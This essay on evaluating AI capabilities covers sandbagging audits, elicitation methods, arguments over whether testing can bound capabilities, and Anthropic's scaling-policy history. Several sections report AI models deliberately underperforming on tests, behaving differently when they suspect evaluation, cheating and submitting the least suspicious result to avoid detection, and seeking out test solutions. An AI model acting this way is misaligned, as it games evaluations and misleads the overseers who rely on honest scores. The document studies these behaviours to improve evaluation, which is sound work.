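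Prompting misled the blue team in a similar way. The team tried many prompts and looked for unusual jumps in performance, but irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, could raise a benign model's score as much as a sandbagger's. Deception probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity associated with lying, correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

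Fine-tuning on one correct example of the task worked best, fully recovering the performance of both sandbaggers. The researchers found this out for Oak only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train models on the hacking exercises. Examples from other tasks also raised Cedar's scores but didn't improve Oak's hacking. So although Greenblatt and colleagues had seen training on some tasks restore performance on others, this can't be relied on when a model hides a single ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either.

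### When training teaches the task

The same fine-tuning also raised the scores of benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions after seeing one example. Most of the models became nearly unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, but only because their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example.

An evaluator who took such a score as a measure of what the model could already do would overestimate its abilities. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises from training on one example but only 13 from its password. Training may have taught it new skills that account for the difference of about 22 points, or the password may not have brought out everything it could do. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself, which would exaggerate the gain.

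AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* addresses some of these problems with a checklist that requires a suitable baseline, a stated type of analysis, a pilot study and protection against test questions leaking into the training data. AISI's researchers also report methods that failed, so that others don't repeat them. Much like METR's guidelines, the protocol also covers fixing egregious failures. It can prevent an evaluator from mistaking memorised questions for ability, but a model could still learn a new skill from training data that contains no test questions.

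The amount of training gives a clue. Two models can start with the same score and finish with the same score, one because it already had the ability and the other because it learned it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a way to tell them apart by measuring how wrong the model's predictions are along the way:

1. Before training on each example, record how much information it would take to tell the model the right answer, given its own prediction. If it gives the answer probability p, this is −log₂ p bits.
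2. Add these up over all n examples.
3. Subtract n times the average number of bits that the finished model needs for new examples.

The remainder is the excess description length, an estimate of how much useful information the model learned from training. Suppose two models train on 100 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits a question, and finish at 0.2 bits. The first model reaches its final level after one example, so its total is 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 leaves 1.8. The second improves steadily and averages 1.1 bits, for a total of 110 and a remainder of 90. The first model's much smaller remainder means it probably had the ability before training.

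*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights gave up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 weights take up 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text, which seems too little to hold the ability itself.

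A small remainder does not prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues showed that a single example can rule out many possible rules at once, so a model can sometimes learn something new very quickly. A model may also improve rapidly at first just by learning the format of the answers. An ability that matters only for rare inputs barely affects the measure, which is a drawback if those inputs are the dangerous ones.

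*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or only became more reliable at something it could already sometimes do. For safety, this matters mainly when the people who might misuse a model can't train it. In that case, a score that depends on what the evaluator taught the model overstates the danger, and the company may pay for safeguards it doesn't need or hold back a harmless model.

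### Whether the model tried

On the conditional account of ability, a failure is evidence of inability only if the model tried. Cedar, for example, had learned to imitate a small model when it wasn't given a password. Asked an easy question about how many musical instruments were in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password. Without the password, it worked through the list, counted five trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The small model got the question wrong in much the same way.

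Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and that any able model would pass her tests if it tried. The model fails. If she puts the chance that an able model would hide the ability at 1%, the chance that this model can do the task is about 1%. If she puts it at 20%, the chance is about 17%. Running ten times as many tests may barely change either result, because a model with a reason to fail the first test may well have the same reason to fail the others. To lower the chance that the model can do the task, she needs evidence that it would not hold back. Her claim about its ability then depends on a claim about its motivation, which has to be true in every test that matters.

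*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how psychologists detect some cases of faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, so a much lower score means that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would score 10 or lower in well under one in a thousand tests.

The method didn't work on small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, the same as random guessing. Larger models can score below chance. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted models to answer school science questions wrongly, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5%, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored 47.5%. The method also can't catch a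 sandbagger like Cedar, which imitates a model that does better than chance.

### Test awareness in released models

To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that leading models can tell evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. The news outlet Upstox reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, which Anthropic called a "moderate effect". However, this finding concerns the model's conduct, and a model can behave better in tests without doing worse on questions about hacking.

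Recognising a test doesn't give a model a reason to fail it, but *Propensities Please* (2026) tested what happens when a model has one. Researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that the task stood in for a test of dangerous abilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. After they trained it on invented documents saying that such tests have consequences and that high scores bring penalties, it sandbagged on 96%. The experiment supplied the motive, so these figures don't measure how often released models sandbag, but they do show that a model's beliefs about a test can greatly affect its score.

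Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as an unsolved problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and concedes that it measures this imperfectly. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to act dishonestly, because people have instructed it to, or because it hopes to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on transcripts of real work inside the company. It also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as evidence from monitoring after release.

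Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging directly, according to its description of the check quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the company's safety document for that model. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 items from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model grade them for sandbagging or refusals. The company thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The commentary doubts that this will stay true and says it could stop being true just when it matters most.

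The auditing game partly supports that worry. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but the red team had trained Cedar to underperform without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues thought that current models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they didn't guarantee this.

Scores can also be misleading when a model isn't trying to look weak. Anthropic has described a model that found a way to cheat on a task and then submitted the least suspicious of several results. Its stated reason was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to hide its ability. Kumari also recounts OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when models trying to do well on a hacking test went looking for its solutions. When a model is trying to do well, a failure is better evidence of inability, but a success may be weak evidence of ability if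 the model obtained the answers.

### From planted abilities to natural ones

Researchers study artificial cases of hidden abilities partly because few natural ones are known, and there are good reasons to expect the two kinds to differ. In one natural case, GPT-3 could sort lists although nobody had deliberately trained it to, and no single password unlocked the ability.

A locked model follows a simple rule about when to perform well. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong behaviour into it deliberately, which may have made that behaviour easier to elicit than an ability the model picked up by accident. When they trained a small model with the lock from the start instead of adding it later, unlocking took two to four times as much data. That was still not much data, but the experiment used a toy task and a model with only 18 million weights.

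A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock than one trained to sandbag, and it might resist training meant to bring out its abilities. But it might also have to work out when and how to fail, which could leave traces in its written reasoning. The auditing game can't show which effect is larger, because both of its sandbagging models came from the same Llama model and sandbagged only because they were trained to.

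Results don't reliably carry over even from one artificial case to another. Adding noise to the weights roughly doubled the scores of models that researchers had prompted to sandbag. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak, the best noise level improved scores by an average of about 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and about 4% on tasks where they weren't. If a method's success depends so much on how researchers hid an ability, its success on password-locked models is weak evidence that it would work on a natural case.

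Failures on these models are more informative because they show that a method can miss an ability the model certainly has. But a method that fails on a model trained to resist it may still work well on one that was only badly prompted. The experiments also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so they can't show how much a better scaffold or a new tool would add.

Fine-tuning on a correct example, the most successful method in the auditing game, also requires someone who can write that example. This is easy for a school science question, but impossible when testing whether a model can design a weapon that no expert knows how to make. An evaluator who grades the model's attempts instead needs a safe way to find out whether the designs would work.

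## Can testing establish a ceiling at all?

Tests on planted abilities can show that an elicitation method misses some abilities, but they cannot show that it finds them all. In 2024 researchers began to argue openly about whether any amount of testing can support the claim that a model lacks an ability. Both sides accepted that one success shows the model has the ability, but they disagreed about what evaluators may conclude when everything they try fails.

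### The case for lower bounds only

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities for as long as evaluators judge models by their behaviour. They relied on three premises:

1. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model.
2. Later scaffolds, fine-tuning and other enhancements can make a model succeed at tasks it used to fail.
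3. A model can pick up a missing skill from the text in its prompt.

The first premise is the most important. On buffer overflows, for instance, Project Naptime showed that GPT-4 Turbo scored low because of limits in the original prompt rather than in the model.

The third premise makes it risky to test a dangerous task one skill at a time. Suppose a task has four steps and a model manages each of them 40% of the time. The model will complete the whole task in about 2.6% of attempts (0.4^4). If a good manual in the prompt raises each step to 80%, the model will complete the task in about 41% of attempts. An evaluator can put a manual in the prompt too, but she has to know which one would help.

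These premises show that a failed search is weak evidence on its own, as Barnett and Thiergart put it in their detailed argument, but not that it stays weak however good the search is. For misuse, evaluators only have to outperform the attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart's objection is practical. They think current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook some threats or fail to draw out the model's full abilities. They add that outsiders can't know how well evaluators would have to do to outperform a state, because its abilities are secret.

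### An argument from the attacker's means

People who make inability arguments defend different claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists "total inability" to cause a catastrophe as one of four grounds for calling a system safe, along with control measures, trustworthiness, and deference to credible AI advisers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an inability claim that applies to a system "regardless of how it is modified or used". No test could support a claim that broad, because it covers unlimited fine-tuning.

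A more defensible claim is that no method within a stated attacker's means will succeed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked this out for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. The template goes from the top claim to the evidence as follows:

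1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Attacks are either of a known kind or new. Developers can't test for new kinds in advance, so they monitor for them after release and keep a plan for taking the system offline.
3. For known kinds, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
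4. The developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack. Here they are hacking exercises like those in InterCode CTF, with one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them.
5. Experiments or expert estimates show how people of different skill levels would score on these tasks. The model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of experience.
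6. The developer chooses how to measure this: automated tests, automated tests with a human helping, or trials in which people use the model.
7. The measured score is below the apprentice's.
8. The evaluators did not under-elicit the model, either through too little effort or because the model was sandbagging.

Goemans and colleagues consider elicitation inadequate if it falls short of what a given attacker could foreseeably do, so the standard rises with the attacker's resources.

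| Attacker | Skill | Means for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years in the field | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Moderately resourced state, or a company that sells break-ins | Experts in every area | $1 million to $10 million and several months |
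| Well-resourced state | Experts in every area, with private data for fine-tuning | $10 million to $1 billion and years |

Even the smallest of these budgets, $1,000, pays for a lot of elicitation. At AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt with 50 million tokens, it buys 100 attempts. At the prices in the Princeton study of hacking agents, it buys more than 200 hours on a high-end processor. An evaluator who gives each task one short attempt has therefore done less elicitation than a disgruntled data analyst could on that budget.

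The template also lists what could undermine each claim. Attackers may keep their improvements to themselves, and a state may fine-tune on a better collection of software flaws than the evaluators have. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the thresholds conservatively, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. They don't say how conservative the thresholds should be, and the safety margin has to cover exactly the cases for which the evaluators have no evidence.

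Some other steps are also weak. Developers may prefer test tasks that their model does badly on. The template offers no evidence for its claim that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. It also puts the easiest attacks first, on the reasoning that a model that can't enable those probably doesn't enable others. But advice with a subtle mistake could be useless to a beginner and still valuable to an expert who notices it.

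Goemans and colleagues treated every claim as either true or false, and suggested that later versions attach probabilities. Doing so could change the conclusion considerably. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketched a similar inability argument, explicitly does not claim that its sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems.

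### Outdoing the attacker

The disagreement is easier to locate with some notation. Let v be the best score the evaluators reach on a dangerous task, m the safety margin, a the best score the attackers could reach, and t the score at which the model becomes dangerous. A ceiling supports the release of a model if

**v + m ≥ a** and **v + m < t**.

Suppose evaluators measure a score v and add a safety margin m. If v + m is below the dangerous level t and at least as high as a, the highest level attackers can reach, then a < t and the attackers can't reach the dangerous level. Once a developer has chosen t and m, checking that v + m < t is simple arithmetic. The dispute is about whether v + m ≥ a, because a depends on a search by attackers that the evaluators never see. Setting t conservatively low has the same effect as increasing m.

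One way to satisfy v + m ≥ a is to make v as large as possible by using a bounding adversary, a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person it replaces. A developer could hire 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse its model. They would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing, and most would be more skilled. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it too. The developer then has to show only that its team searched better than the attackers would, not that it found the best method, which avoids the first premise of Barnett and Thiergart. Facts about staff, money and access can support this claim.

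Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a lower standard. Its evaluators aim for the score likely to be reachable with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". DeepMind considered putting in more quality-adjusted effort than the attacker, but thought this was probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. It accepted that a model's score can always be improved somehow, and left open how much elicitation is appropriate.

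Evaluators need a margin even if they put in as much effort as each attacker. If the evaluators and one attacker are equally good and work independently, each has a 50% chance of scoring higher. Against N such attackers, the chance that at least one beats the evaluators is N/(N + 1), which is 90% for nine attackers. The margin has to cover the best attacker's lead over the evaluators. That lead could be small if everyone is already close to the model's limit, or very large if an attacker discovers something like Naptime.

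The same arithmetic shows why bounding adversaries work badly for a model with public weights. No company can hire a team that matches what the whole research community can do over years. While a model stays on the developer's own servers, each test result only has to hold until the next test, but once the weights are public, the developer has to forecast how much more other people will learn to get out of the model.

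### Ceilings with a probability attached

Some evaluators concede that testing cannot guarantee a ceiling but think it can establish a probabilistic one. For example, they might conclude that someone who spends $1 million on elicitation over the next four years has at most a 5% chance of getting a given model past a stated level. In the notation above, the requirement becomes that v + m ≥ a with at least 95% probability.

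To support such a claim, evaluators would measure how scores rise with money, staff time and computing power, and extrapolate to larger budgets. Suppose teams with $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million reach 20%, 28% and 36% on a set of tasks. The trend gives 44% for $10 million. If errors in earlier forecasts of this sort were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the one-sided upper 95% bound is about 52%. Evaluators would then have a margin of 16 points over the best measured score, based on data rather than a guess.

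It is hard to get enough data on how accurate the forecasts are. To show with 95% confidence that such bounds hold at least 95% of the time, evaluators would need 59 independent forecasts without a single miss (0.95^59 is about 4.8%). Past errors may also come from periods of steady improvement, unlike the jump that came with step-by-step reasoning. Critics suspect that the probabilities would just be experts' impressions. Defenders reply that even bad forecasts would be useful, because developers should be more cautious if capabilities turn out not to follow predictable trends.

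In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper with no sign of peer review, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object to the usual comparison of AI with aircraft and medical devices. They object because engineers in those fields know most of the ways things fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions, while advanced AI has no comparable limits yet. They still consider behavioural tests often adequate for "narrow capability bounds", but not for verifying bounds on catastrophic capability. The boundary between the two is unclear. In their list of claim types, behavioural tests suffice to show that a capability is present, but the list has no entry for showing that one is absent.

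Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also a preprint with no sign of peer review, offers a way to calculate how much a failed search is worth. Applied to abilities, it works like this. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure finds the ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it reports the ability in a model that doesn't. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability are multiplied by

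**[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n**.

Suppose a test campaign flags a dangerous model with probability q₁ and a harmless one with probability q₀. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one campaign that doesn't flag the model divides the odds that it is dangerous by 9. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five independent campaigns that don't flag the model divide those odds by only about 7.6, because the procedure flags harmless models almost as often as dangerous ones.

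Evaluators can estimate q₁ by testing a positive control, a model known to have the ability, such as a password-locked one. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure finds the ability, and without that figure nobody can judge how much a failure to find it in another model means. Evaluators can also easily overstate n, the number of trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each responding to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over.

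A fixed list of prompts would rarely find an obscure ability even if the model had it, so q₁ is close to zero. Kaur therefore holds that a clean result on such a list, however long, is almost no evidence that a model is incapable under every elicitation method. Claims about how often a model produces harmful output are easier to support. For each harm rate, the table gives the number of prompts, all without a harmful answer, needed to multiply the odds in favour of half that rate over the full rate by ten.

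| Harm rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for only the first row. These rates also combine a model's ability with its tendency to answer rather than refuse.

The formula can quantify the original dispute. Suppose that 5% of the models that have a dangerous ability would show it only in response to a technique nobody has invented. Every campaign will miss the ability in these models, so the campaigns are not independent, and no number of failures can divide the odds that a model has the ability by more than 20. If the odds were even at the start, the chance that the model has the ability never falls below about 5%. Barnett and Thiergart in effect point out that nobody knows the real share. It might be 1% or 50%,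 and only systematic retesting of old models could narrow it down.

### When the model is the attacker

For a system acting on its own, *a* is the best result it could reach with its own abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can't put an upper limit on *a*, because a misaligned system might be much better at using its abilities than people are at bringing them out. Fine-tuning can't close that gap on tasks where no human can write the training examples. Testing could also come too late, since a model could cause a loss of control during training or internal use, before the final tests.

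Defenders of testing propose replacing the untrusted model with an adversary whose results can serve as an upper bound. Suppose a company wants to know how many hidden flaws its model could plant in the company's code. A red team prompts or trains a copy of the model to plant as many as it can while the company's monitoring system tries to catch them. The result is an upper bound if the copy is at least as good at sabotage as the original would be.

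Fine-tuning a copy of a model may not reveal the most the model can do, even if the copy does what evaluators ask. Human demonstrations may teach it a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse. A model could also deliberately underperform on a single task. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and fine-tune on five chosen at random, there is a 50% chance they miss that task.

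Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, another preprint with no sign of peer review, formalized the worry about sandbagging. The paper treats both the model and the evaluator as agents that can tell some inputs apart and not others. An agent that sees a difference can answer as if it didn't, but one that doesn't see it can't answer as if it did, just as a strong chess player can play like a weak one but not the reverse. Mahran proved that tests of behaviour can set a lower bound on the distinctions a model draws but not an upper bound, and that no such test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

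The theorem is about what is possible in principle, so it provides little evidence about how often this happens. It assumes the model can give any pattern of answers, though a model might not be able to work out what a weaker one would say. It also counts a fine-tuned copy as a different agent. In AISI's auditing game, both sandbagging models imitated a small model well, but training on one correct example still restored their performance.

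A model's cooperation with testing matters less for misuse, because a model that hides an ability from everyone hides it from criminals too. Goemans and colleagues therefore treat sandbagging as less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. The exception is a model that recognises tests and underperforms only on them, since attackers using the evaluators' method would then get better results than the evaluators did.

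### Proofs about the worst case

Other formal papers deal with how hard it is to find rare behaviour in a model built to hide it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that if a fraction ε of inputs triggers the behaviour, random testing needs at least ln(1/η)/ε queries to detect it with probability 1 − η. At 95%, this is the rule of three again, so detecting behaviour triggered by one input in a million takes about 3 million queries. In the worst case, choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't remove the problem while the number of queries is well below 1/ε.

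*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in computing time. If someone supplies a case in which a model leaks something it shouldn't, anyone can check it directly. Deciding whether such a case exists is NP-complete even when prompts have a maximum length, so no known method is always fast. Both results are about the hardest possible models, and a released model may be much easier to search.

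A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs in a finite number of steps, which testing cannot do. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that Alan Turing's undecidability theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether programs are safe, but does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Its example is a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a developer runs a model. A proof that the sandbox is safe guarantees safety in practice only under four conditions, one of which is that the software checking the proof is sound.

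A formal proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen. This is feasible for a sandbox, where the statement might be that data leaves only through one channel. The claim "the model cannot help anyone attack a power station" has no agreed formal version, and its truth depends on people as well as code. Proofs are therefore more promising for confining a capable model than for showing that a model lacks a capability.

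### Data that would test the premises

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts that evaluators could collect.

| Premise | Who questions it | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators search at least as well as the attackers | Barnett and Thiergart, for current evaluations | Give a second team the attacker's budget and access, and record how often it beats v + m |
| The margin covers later improvements | Barnett and Thiergart | Retest old models with new methods on a fixed schedule, and publish every result |
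| The procedure would find the ability if it were there | Kaur, where nobody has measured this | Run it on models known to have the ability, preferably ones that another team prepared |
| The model tries as hard in tests as in use | Mahran | Compare test scores with records of real use, and with scores after fine-tuning |

The experiment in the first row would be inexpensive to run for a simulated attacker with $1,000. If the second team failed to beat v + m in all of 20 independent trials, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that such an attacker would succeed less than about 14% of the time. Sixty failures in 60 trials would lower that limit to below 5%, and the trials would cost at most $60,000 in attack budgets, plus the teams' wages. To simulate a state that spends $10 million on one operation, 60 trials would cost $600 million, and the evaluators still couldn't give the second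 team the state's secret methods.

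## Safeguards for models whose incapability cannot be shown, 2024 to 2025

A developer that cannot prove its model incapable still has to decide how to release it. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic added safeguards when a model passed a warning test. In October 2024 it shifted the burden of proof by committing to add them unless it could make a good case that the model fell short of the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic applied this rule to one of its models, and OpenAI made a similar decision about one of its products.

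### Tests that left out standard techniques

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reviewed the company's first year under the previous policy and listed a few ways it had fallen short. The company had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tasks. Some tests had left out standard elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic thought these techniques might have improved performance slightly, but it considered the risk minimal because its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

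By then chain-of-thought prompting was more than two years old, and any user could get much of its benefit by adding one sentence to a prompt. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post published the same day, objected to the company's stronger statement that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". The post compared this with Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. They thought their method of removing refusals might have damaged its abilities, and that their prompts and scaffolds were probably far from optimal, especially in the weapons tests. But the post accepted that better elicitation would probably not have taken the model past a threshold.

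An Anthropic researcher who had worked on the policy replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the thresholds were far enough away that the risk of crossing them was still low. So the two agreed on the decision but not on the sentence justifying it. Suppose a model scores 10 on a scale where 50 is dangerous. If better elicitation would add 20 points, the gap is substantial, but the model is still safe at 30. The researcher's reply holds as long as the gap is under 40 points. However, some of the tests that measured the distance to the thresholds had left out the elicitation techniques.

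A commenter in the discussion also raised a problem with Anthropic's warning tests. Anthropic's staff called the capability threshold the red line. Their yellow line, which was supposed to be lower, was the test score above which they could no longer rule out that a model had reached the red line. For autonomy, the red line was success on more than half of a broad class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the yellow line was success on half of five such tasks. The commenter pointed out that if those five are a fair sample, a model past the red line could easily miss the yellow line by chance. A model that can do 60% of the whole class would pass two or fewer of the five about 32% of the time. Anthropic counts a task as passed if the model succeeds once in ten tries, which partly compensates for this.

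### The assessment in versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of the policy divided testing into a quick check and a full assessment. In the quick check, Anthropic would ask whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of two changes would count:

- an increase of 4x or more in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the fields where the risks lie;
- six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation.

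If neither had happened, the model needed no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

The old policy had required tests every three months. Anthropic said this schedule had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic counted elicitation progress in calendar months because it had no better measure. But elicitation does not improve at a steady rate, so this rule requires a new assessment after six months of minor tweaks but not when a technique as useful as chain-of-thought prompting appears a month after the last assessment.

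Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how far a model could advance between full assessments. When defining one of its thresholds, the company informally estimated that improvements made after training are worth 3x in effective compute per year. Six months of them would be worth about 1.7x (the square root of 3). If the developer has also increased effective compute through training by just under 4x, the total is nearly 7x, more than the 6x margin in the 2023 policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests that 3x a year is probably too high. But that figure is an average, and Davidson and colleagues had found single techniques worth 5x or more on some benchmarks.

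Anthropic promised to make the quick check "routinely" but set no interval. If it checked every two months, one check could fall at five and a half months, just before the six-month mark, and the next at seven and a half. A commenter assumed that Anthropic meant to start a full assessment by the six-month mark. The post's author agreed that this was surely the intention but wanted the company to say so explicitly. Under the policy, Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and make the resulting decision within about a month of either change.

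In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This had four parts:

1. **Threats.** Make a convincing case that it has identified the most likely and most serious combinations of attacker, method and harm, and has not left a substantial risk untested.
2. **Tests.** Produce strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, explain the results, and check that low scores come from the model rather than from a badly designed test.
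3. **Elicitation.** Show that researchers cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model, when they have enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers.
4. **Forecast.** Estimate informally how much further training and elicitation will raise the scores before the next full assessment.

For the third part, Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. It would therefore test versions of the model without that training. It would at least fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible, so that evaluators would not mistake a refusal for an inability. It would also take into account any scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

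The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, based on a written report they shared with the board. The forum critic thought this was little more than two people deciding, and wanted strong outside audits. An Anthropic employee answered that he knew of no outside group that could do such an audit yet. Someone from METR disagreed, saying that companies' reluctance to provide access and information was a bigger obstacle than any limits on METR's capacity or expertise.

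If Anthropic could not make its case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. It would then introduce the stronger safeguards and test whether the model needed stronger ones still. Only the middle row of this table depends on who has the burden of proof:

| What the evidence shows | Safeguards if the developer must find danger first | Safeguards if the developer must show safety first |
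|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below the threshold | Weaker | Weaker |
| The model could be on either side | Weaker | Stronger |
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Stronger | Stronger |

In a note to its policy, Anthropic said there might be a substantial period when a model has not been shown to be close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

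The assessment stayed the same in the next two versions, though the thresholds changed. Version 2.0 had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model would reach if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also split the threshold for automating AI research into two.

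### Headroom for theft and later fine-tuning

By "widely accessible" enhancements, Anthropic meant ones available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also left headroom for changes to the model after testing, since customers might modify the model through an Anthropic fine-tuning product, or somebody might steal it in the following months, and either could result in a model that reached a threshold. In a note to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It gave no figure for the headroom and did not replace the numerical margin of 2023 with a new one.

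Fine-tuning by customers is easier to guard against than theft, because Anthropic runs the service and can refuse dangerous training data. A thief can keep improving stolen weights for years. At Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, later techniques would give a 9x gain after two years and 27x after three, so headroom meant to cover a few months would run out. The stolen model would also become less useful to the thief if newer models offered the same help to anyone.

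The safeguards against theft also rested partly on an assumed limit to the model's capabilities. The level 3 security standard was meant to stop most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic left them out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The company was assuming it could show this kind of limit for states, although it had given up on showing that the model could not help a novice.

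In version 2.0, Anthropic's security standard also did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded any insider who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Because the standard now covered fewer thefts, safety depended more on the headroom.

Anthropic could also reduce the risk by training in smaller steps. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready.

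### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post by the Anthropic employee who led the next rewrite of the policy, explains that the company did so because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. According to the post, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence more than nine months later that the risk was high, despite extensive work that included a well-funded randomised trial.

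As its policy required, Anthropic also tested Opus 4 against the next thresholds up, which cover helping states with weapons and automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It concluded that the model did not need level 4 safeguards, although it was unwilling to claim that the model fell below the lower threshold. These positions are consistent because the same test score leaves more room below a higher threshold.

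The level 3 safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave its network, which makes it slower to steal something as large as a model's weights.

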